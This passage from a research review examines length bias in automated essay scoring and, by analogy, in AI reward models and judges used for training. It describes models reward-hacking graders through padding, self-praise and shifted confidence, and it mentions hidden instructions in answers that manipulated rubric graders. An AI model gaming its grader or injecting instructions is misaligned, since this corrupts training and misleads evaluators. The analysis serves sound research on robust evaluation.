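*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* reports length correlations for this Llama model only. On ASAP 2.0, length correlated at 0.71 with human scores and 0.47 with the model's. Human readers gave an essay about half a point more for every extra 100 words, and the model gave about a quarter of a point more. The paper concludes that the model followed the content criteria more strictly than the human readers did and avoided a human tendency to confuse length with quality.

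A simpler explanation is that the model disagreed with the readers a lot, which by itself weakens the correlation between the model's scores and length. If the model's scores were just the readers' scores plus random errors, the model's correlation with length would be the readers' correlation with length multiplied by the correlation between the two sets of scores.

The study reports kappa rather than that second correlation, but one can be converted into the other. If *s* and *t* are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores and *b* is the gap between their averages, then

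*r* = kappa × (*s*² + *t*² + *b*²) / 2*st*.

The fourth column of the next table gives values computed with this formula, averaged over the separate qualities for DREsS and ELLIPSE. The last column shows how closely the model's scores would follow length if they were only a noisy copy of the readers' scores.

| Collection | Length and human scores | Length and model's scores | Human and model's scores | Length and a noisy copy |
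|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| DREsS | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

On ASAP 2.0, the model's scores correlated with length about as strongly as a noisy copy of the readers' scores would. The lower correlation is therefore weak evidence that the model was better than the readers at separating length from quality. On DREsS and ELLIPSE, the model's scores correlated with length considerably more strongly than a noisy copy would. The model may have given essays extra credit for length, or it may have noticed real strengths of longer essays that the readers valued less. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't test padded versions of the essays.

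#### Strictness and length

The paper also concludes that the models' systematic bias came mainly from strictness, not from relying too much on length. Most of the models gave lower scores than human readers, especially for grammar and spelling. With the short prompt, even the best model scored grammar in ELLIPSE about a point too low on a five-point scale. On ASAP 2.0 with the full guide, its average was only 0.05 of a point below the readers', while the larger GPT-OSS model's was 0.68 below.

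This is a reasonable account of why the averages differ, but a model's strictness is a separate problem from any advantage it gives longer essays. The researchers recommend measuring the average error on a small set of human-scored essays and correcting for it. On ELLIPSE, five essays were usually enough to detect the error. Adding a constant to every score would make a strict model less strict without changing any advantage for longer essays.

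### Fitted and instructed graders

Language models agree with human readers much better when they are fitted to human scores than when they are given instructions. Ormerod and Kehat (2025), in *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models*, fitted six models to 17,307 ASAP 2.0 essays and tested them on another 7,421. The next table combines some of their results with the instructed Llama model's. The figure for word count is an estimate that assumes a rule that converts word counts into scores with the same average and spread as the readers' scores, then rounds them.

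| Method | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters, short prompt | 0.53 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters, full guide | 0.60 |
| Word count alone | About 0.68 |
| Second human reader | 0.745 |
| DeBERTa, fitted | 0.790 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, fitted | 0.792 |
| Longformer, fitted | 0.798 |

A baseline using only essay length would have matched the readers' scores better than the best instructed model did. The fitted models clearly beat that baseline and agreed with the readers more closely than a second reader did, but their scores probably also followed length more closely than the readers' scores did.

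Like the older regression programs, neural networks are trained to predict the readers' scores, and they can learn to use length from the text even without a word count among their inputs. By the rule used earlier for IntelliMetric, an ideally fitted scorer that correlated with the readers at 0.80 and made full use of length would produce scores that correlate with length at an estimated 0.71/0.80, or about 0.89. Ormerod and Kehat compared their models by agreement, which doesn't measure how closely each model's scores followed length.

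An instructed model isn't trained on the essays' scores. If the scoring guide requires a clear position and good evidence, the model should be less likely to reproduce human readers' tendency to give longer essays higher scores. But it may have learned to associate length with quality during its general training, and a guide that requires well-developed ideas indirectly requires some length.

Instructions also don't fully control how a model grades. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) told two models to grade only the correctness of the content and not to penalise grammar, style or informal language. The researchers wrote 20 short essay answers and reworded each one, intending to keep its content the same. Informal wording still lowered essay scores by an average of 1.90 points out of 10 with Llama 3.3 and 1.20 with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Answers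 in mathematics and programming lost little or nothing. Jadhav and colleagues did not test length, but their results give good reason to doubt that telling a model to ignore length would be enough.

A few hundred essays can be enough to fit a grader. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used a version of Google's Gemma 3 fitted to only 480 TOEFL essays on two topics. On 12,100 essays about eight other topics, it put 78% in the same band (low, medium or high) as ETS's readers did. Within each band, it scored essays by speakers of European languages 0.2 to 0.3 of a point higher than essays by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. By contrast, e-rater's largest error on the GRE favoured candidates from mainland China. The two results are not directly comparable, since each of Gayed's bands covers a range of human scores and the European-language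 writers may have been nearer the top of that range.

The model placed only two essays from ETS's low band in its high band. One had 442 words, more than twice the low band's median, so the model may have overrated its length. The essay's content may also explain the high score, since Gayed found that it gave four distinct reasons, each with an example. The text breaks off mid-sentence, so the copy in the collection may not be what ETS's readers scored.

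### Essays too long for the model

Many fitted scorers process only the beginning of a long essay. BERT and most later language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compare each token with the others, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. BERT has a limit of 512 tokens, and many later models, including DeBERTa, have the same limit.

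English prose has very roughly 1.3 tokens per word, so an essay reaches the token limit after about 390 words. Based on the average and spread of essay lengths in ASAP 2.0, roughly two in five of its essays would be longer. The usual solution is to cut off the text beyond the limit. Most answers in the original 2012 ASAP collection were short enough to fit, so earlier researchers had little opportunity to see the effects of cutting essays short.

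Cutting essays off at a model's input limit caps the reward for length but does not remove it. Padding at the end of a 500-word essay can't raise its score, because the model never receives it, and padding near the beginning would push some of the writer's argument past the limit. But the model can still score a 390-word essay above a 150-word one because it is longer, and it can learn that an essay that fills the available space is long.

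Ormerod and Kehat compared DeBERTa with models that can read much more. Longformer, which reads up to about 4,000 tokens, had the best agreement with human scores, but its lead was tiny:

| Grade | Average words in test essays | DeBERTa, 512 tokens | Longformer, about 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 268 | 0.696 | 0.698 |
| 8 | 296 | 0.659 | 0.658 |
| 10 | 356 | 0.800 | 0.811 |

The small gain appears only in grade 10, where the essays are longest, which is consistent with the missing text mattering a little. For most essays, the first few hundred words predict the reader's score almost as well as the whole text. Perhaps writers who begin well usually continue well, or readers decide on a score early.

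Ormerod and Kehat, who work for the testing company Cambium Assessment, argue that the main reason to use longer limits is to let a program assess an essay's organisation, rather than to raise agreement. Scoring guides include organisation among the things readers must judge, but a program that never receives the conclusion can only predict a reader's judgement of it. Reading the whole essay fixes this problem but also gives a fitted model more information about length, and so more opportunity to reward padding at the end.

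### Padding tests on newer graders

The newest tests give conflicting results on whether padding still raises scores. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, found that a fitted DeBERTa scorer was highly susceptible to duplicated text. Adding a second copy of the essay raised its score by an average of 0.93 points on a 1-to-6 scale, according to Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*. If the scorer had DeBERTa's usual input limit, a copy at the end of a long essay would have been cut off, so most of the gain must have come from shorter essays.

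Walsh and Ivan, of Acuity Insights, got the opposite result from a different kind of system. The company's test asks students how they would handle difficult situations, such as a conflict between the leaders of a group project. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series first check each answer for specific features, such as a proposal for resolving the conflict. A regression fitted to human ratings then combines those features into a score from 1 to 5.

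They chose 545 answers across the full range of scores and added four kinds of text to each one.

| Added text | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| A copy of the answer | 107 | 2.82 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 |
| A retelling of the situation | 96 | 3.12 |
| A stock sentence about being respectful | 66 | 3.28 |

Duplicating the answer lowered the score, while retelling the situation added more than 40 words but made no difference. The system's design probably helps explain this. A second copy of an answer contains the same proposal, so the language model has nothing new to find. The regression can weight only the features it receives, and repetition should not add any.

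The stock sentence added only 12 words but raised the average score by 0.17 points. It describes a way of behaving, which the test is meant to assess, so it may deserve some credit. But it would fit almost any of the situations, much like the shell language in GRE essays. The scores also became less spread out, which suggests that weaker answers gained the most. Walsh and Ivan tested only one such sentence and call for more research on them.

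Their results are encouraging for this system but are weaker evidence about essays. The average answer had 54 words, and even the duplicated answers were only about as long as the shortest SAT samples that Perelman counted. The test also isn't meant to measure writing ability. For example, the system largely ignored spelling errors, which an essay grader shouldn't do.

Instructed models vary too. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five general-purpose models on comparing two answers to the same question, a different task from scoring students' essays. It used two tests to distinguish a preference for longer answers from an ability to recognise a complete answer. In one test, the longer answer contained filler, while in the other, the longer answer was better because the shorter one had been cut off.

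Three models preferred the answer with filler, with bias scores of 0.24, 0.40 and 0.44, where zero means no preference. Anthropic's Claude scored −0.12, a slight preference for the version without filler. When one answer was cut off, all four models chose the complete one 88% to 100% of the time. A judge can therefore identify complete answers and still reward padding, so a test that used only truncated answers would have missed this difference between the models.

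Newer graders also need testing with nonsense. Walsh and Ivan came closest when they randomly altered half the characters in each answer, which made the text almost unreadable and lowered the average score to 1.70. BABEL's nonsense is harder to detect because its sentences are fluent. Walsh and Ivan also paired answers with the wrong questions. The average fell from 3.11 to 1.69 when the new question tested a different skill, but only to 2.38 when it tested the same skill, so a generally sensible answer to another question kept much of its credit.

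### Automated scoring in use

Kabra and colleagues estimated in 2020 that automated systems had scored about fifteen million test takers in three years. Singla and colleagues reported that public schools in Ohio used automated scoring without human intervention, and proposed using their detectors to choose which essays a person should read. In a high-stakes test, this would work only if padded essays looked unusual enough for a detector to flag.

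Acuity Insights uses its test mainly to give students feedback during their studies, so an undeserved point matters less than it would on an entrance exam. Even so, Walsh and Ivan recommend a separate check for unusual answers. Only 35% of the answers paired with a question about a different skill got the lowest possible score, as did only 13% of those paired with a question about the same skill. Walsh and Ivan also urge other developers to test their systems with altered answers.

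Outside researchers often can't run such tests. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tried automated grading on Estonian exam essays in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, and published their code and the predicted scores. They were not free to publish the full essays, so other researchers can't pad the same essays and have them graded again.

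## Essay scoring as a precedent for AI graders used in training

AI developers also grade text by machine, and they often use the scores to train another model. If the grader rewards length, training encourages that model to write longer answers, much as a student might write longer essays after learning that they score higher. The history of essay scoring may therefore help predict how this kind of training can go wrong.

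### How a grader trains another model

The grader is often a reward model. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes this as typically a language model that gives a response a single score instead of producing text. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, explain how developers fit one. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and training adjusts the reward model until the preferred answers tend to score higher. If the two answers score R₁ and R₂, the estimated probability that a person prefers the first is

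exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

With scores of 2 and 1, this is about 0.73. If people chose the second answer, training would shrink or reverse the gap.

Developers can instead give a language model written instructions and use it as a judge. They don't have to fit it to human preferences first, but they can check how often it makes the same choices as people. Either kind of grader can then train another model:

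1. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The grader scores them.
3. A training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
4. The adjusted model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

Training a model with a grader fitted to people's choices, called a reward model, is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score, equal to λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. A larger λ keeps the model closer to how it originally wrote.

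The argument from precedent is that people favour longer texts on average, a grader fitted to their choices learns the same preference, and a model trained on that grader's scores then writes longer texts that are no better. On the last step, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) notes that a model trained on AI judges' scores may learn to exploit the judges' biases instead of improving its answers.

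Few publications compare AI graders with essay scoring, and none appears to do so explicitly for reward models. Singhal and colleagues cite no research on essay scoring. The closest work is Nagl's *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), which requires that padding not raise a score and lists ETS's *Stumping E-Rater* among its references, but it covers exams and benchmarks, not training. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) uses methods from educational measurement to audit language models that score essays, and cites Attali and Burstein on e-rater. RAND has tested automatic graders for AI evaluation on benchmarks that include argumentative essays.

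### From people's preferences to the grader's

Singhal and colleagues studied three collections of paired answers. In WebGPT, people chose between answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, which consists of conversations, an automatic procedure assigned the preference labels, so they are not direct evidence of what people prefer. The last column of the table is an estimate, explained below.

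| Collection | Longer answer preferred | Reward model picks the preferred answer | Correlation of reward and length | Correlation expected from fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 0.49 |

People preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of WebGPT comparisons, a weaker preference than the SAT correlation of 0.62 between essay length and score would imply. If lengths and scores follow bell curves and correlate at r, the longer of two texts has the higher score with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. A correlation of 0.62 corresponds to 71%, while 55.7% corresponds to a correlation of only 0.18. Some of this difference could be because the paired answers were similar in length, just as a word limit weakens the correlation among essays.

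*PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual study, also found only a slight preference for longer answers. The preference was a little stronger in people than in AI judges, and weakened when the two answers differed by more than 100 words.

The WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, far higher than that of people's choices. The rule used earlier for IntelliMetric predicts much of this increase. The model picked the preferred answer 61.5% of the time, which corresponds, by the same bell-curve formula, to a correlation of 0.35 with people's choices. An ideally fitted reward model would therefore correlate with length at 0.18/0.35, or about 0.50. The Stack model's correlation with length is close to its expected value, but those of the other two models are well above theirs. These estimates are rough, partly because the researchers measured the correlations on newly generated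 answers rather than on the pairs people had compared.

Singhal and colleagues offer an explanation for the excess. The reward models learned little from most pairs and made confident predictions mainly on those where people had preferred the longer answer. In most of their confident errors, they scored the longer answer higher when people had preferred the shorter one. Length may have dominated because it was the easiest pattern to learn.

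More recent graders vary in how much they favour length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between reward and length for reward models it describes as trained to have no length bias. Longer answers may also have been better, so those figures don't measure bias alone. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 favoured them 9.9 points more, but two smaller models favoured them about 2 points less. Leaving out the three AI judges with the lowest validity raised the average excess over people from 4.7 points to 6.5, so poor judges alone don't explain the preference for length.

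As in essay scoring, many AI graders, though not all, give longer responses higher scores, and a grader can favor length considerably more than people do.

### What the trained model does with it

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models get high scores without doing the task well, says they most often do so through stylistic shortcuts, especially length. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, RLHF lengthened the average WebGPT answer from 100 tokens to 230. To see how much of the higher reward came from length, the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training. The improvement at similar length was only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The 2% is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training were similar in length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer,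 the figure was 15%.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the highest score to answers of a target length. Language models, used in place of human annotators, compared the resulting answers with the original model's.

| Collection | Preferred to the original model after ordinary RLHF | Preferred after training on length alone |
|---|---|---|
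| WebGPT | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% |

This is the closest equivalent to a length-only baseline for essays, and the learned reward models hardly beat it. The simulated annotators may themselves favour length, so human annotators might have found a bigger difference between the reward models and the baseline.

However, training on length alone must have done more than make the models pad their answers. On WebGPT, it produced answers averaging only 118 tokens. When the researchers instead took the longest of eight answers from the original model, the average was 141 tokens, but the annotators preferred those answers only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, which made more descriptive writing the easier way to reach the target length.

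*Writing-Zero* (2025) has clearer evidence of useless text. Its developers trained one creative-writing model with a conventional reward model and another with a grader that itself generates text. The first model's answers averaged 1,872 in length, including 417 of unnecessary explanation or self-praise. The second model's answers averaged 1,292, including 58 of such material. This material accounts for about 62% of the difference in length. The developers also used different training algorithms for the two models, so the grader may not be the only cause.

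Written criteria don't necessarily remove the incentive to write longer answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a grader checked answers against a list of requirements, and the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778 during training. Longer answers met more of the requirements to include something, but length was almost unrelated to meeting the requirements to leave something out. This resembles the 2012 question about docking airships, where naming more obstacles earned more marks. Some of the added material may have been useful, but each extra claim could also be wrong. The paper reports the link as a correlation and does not claim that the requirements caused the growth.

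### Differences between students and models

Training an AI model can exploit a bonus for length too small for any student to notice. Students get few attempts at an exam, and most never see which sentences earned them credit, while a model in training gets a score for every answer and changes in response. In theory, optimal training with a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(R/λ), where R is the answer's reward and λ is the penalty's weight, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With Singhal and colleagues' usual λ of 0.04, if one answer's reward is just 0.1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other grows about 12-fold. That 0.1 is small compared with the 0.82 by which ordinary RLHF raised the average reward on WebGPT. Real training may stop well short of this theoretical optimum.

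Students as a group have more attempts than any one student, because coaching schools can pass on what worked. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes low-skilled candidates who memorise templates to fool automated scoring. A model trained against an AI grader can learn to exploit it in the same way, but faster.

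A small amount of optimisation can help even when the grader is imperfect. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies cases in which optimising an imperfect measure improves behaviour at first and then makes it worse. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes a 2020 example in which a model trained to summarise text eventually scored high with its reward model but low with human evaluators. A student who tries to write a bit more may develop an argument further and never reach the point where extra length makes the essay worse. Essay scoring may therefore understate the harm that heavy training against an imperfect grader can do.

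The argument that length in a timed essay reflects the writer's fluency doesn't apply to a model, which can easily add 500 words. The College Board's argument that developing a point takes space still applies, and Singhal and colleagues accept that longer answers may be more informative.

However, reward may stop rising with length once answers are very long. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that reward rose steadily with length for short answers and more slowly for medium ones, but had only a weak, erratic relationship with length for very long ones. Page's fourth root of essay length also gave less credit for each extra word, but it continued to rise at every length.

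Current graders can also respond to content that e-rater could not measure. Some of the judges in *Judging the Judges* penalized filler while still favoring complete answers, and duplicating an answer lowered its score in Walsh and Ivan's test. Padding might be a poor strategy for a model trained against such a grader. But neither study trained a model this way, and a model that can't gain from crude repetition may learn subtler padding that raises its score.

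Because AI graders can follow language, instructions hidden in an answer can also manipulate them. Nagl cites a study in which this worked on graders with written criteria in 56.9% of attempts on average. E-rater could not have followed such instructions, since it only measured features of the text.

### What the remedies remove

Testing companies and AI developers have tried several ways to reduce the reward for length, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

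| Remedy | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Divide counts by length | Higher counts that come only from having more text | Credit for length through other features |
| Hold length fixed in evaluation | A longer-winded model's advantage in a ranking | The incentive to write more during training |
| Penalise length in training | Long answers | Other ways to get an undeserved score |
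| Flag odd texts | Repetition, nonsense and other extreme cases | Padding that looks ordinary |
| Add a human reader | Mistakes that only the machine makes | Preferences that people share with it |

Dividing a count by essay length works best when the count is of faults. E-rater's use of error rates stopped long essays from losing marks just for having more room for errors, though its measures of organisation and development still rewarded length. Dividing a count of merits by length can overcorrect. An answer that makes four relevant points in 200 words has two per 100 words, while one that makes six in 400 words has only 1.5. Scoring by the rate would favour the first answer even if the reader needed all six points.

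Researchers often hold length fixed when comparing models. AlpacaEval is a leaderboard on which an AI judge compares each model's answers with a baseline model's. *ODIN*, a 2024 paper on reward models, notes that openly available models had climbed the leaderboard by exploiting the GPT-4 judge's preference for length. In 2024 AlpacaEval's developers introduced a length-controlled score, which uses a regression to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. This adjustment makes the ranking harder to inflate but, like holding essay length constant, can remove credit that longer answers deserve.

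Changing the reward itself goes further, with mixed results. Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data so that the longer answer won about as often as the shorter one. On Stack, the resulting model wrote shorter answers than the original, and the simulated annotators preferred them to ordinary RLHF's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing eliminated the reward model's bias toward length, but the reward model then scored the preferred answer higher only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

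Penalising length directly can create other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for every 100 tokens. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty left both at their original levels. The researchers conclude that the model learned to produce another feature that the reward model scored highly. Some of the change could instead come directly from brevity, since a short answer has less room for doubts and qualifications.

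Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none gave enough evidence that it had removed a bias without creating another problem. Researchers usually test a corrected grader on a fixed set of answers, but training against that grader produces different answers. Even without further training, a correction in *One Bias After Another* increased one reward model's correlation with length from 0.37 to 0.44 on texts other than those used to develop it. ETS's tests of e-rater's weights had a similar limitation, because the essays came from candidates who were not responding to the new weights. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing answers produced by optimising against the corrected grader, and measuring confidence and flattery as well as length.

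Flagging odd texts can catch what a score misses, but writers adapt, and Samant and colleagues stress that detectors for memorised templates need regular updating. The KL penalty plays a similar role in training by discouraging answers that the original model would have been unlikely to write. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, the average WebGPT answer fell from 230 tokens to 120, though simulated annotators preferred answers from the model trained with the usual penalty 55% of the time. Neither flagging nor the penalty does much about padding made of ordinary sentences.

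A human reader would reject BABEL's nonsense and might notice hidden instructions. Nagl recommends that an examiner read every script when a mark counts, and German law requires examiners to evaluate each one personally. Developers can't have people read every answer a model writes in training, but they can have people read a sample. Drawing that sample from the trained model's own answers would help reveal habits absent from the original preference data.

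People may also reward padding, as the NeurIPS reviewers did when they saw only one version of a review. They would notice it more easily if they compared each answer with a version that had the padding cut out. This would be similar to the experiment Kobrin and colleagues proposed for SAT essays, but with a model's answers instead of students' essays.
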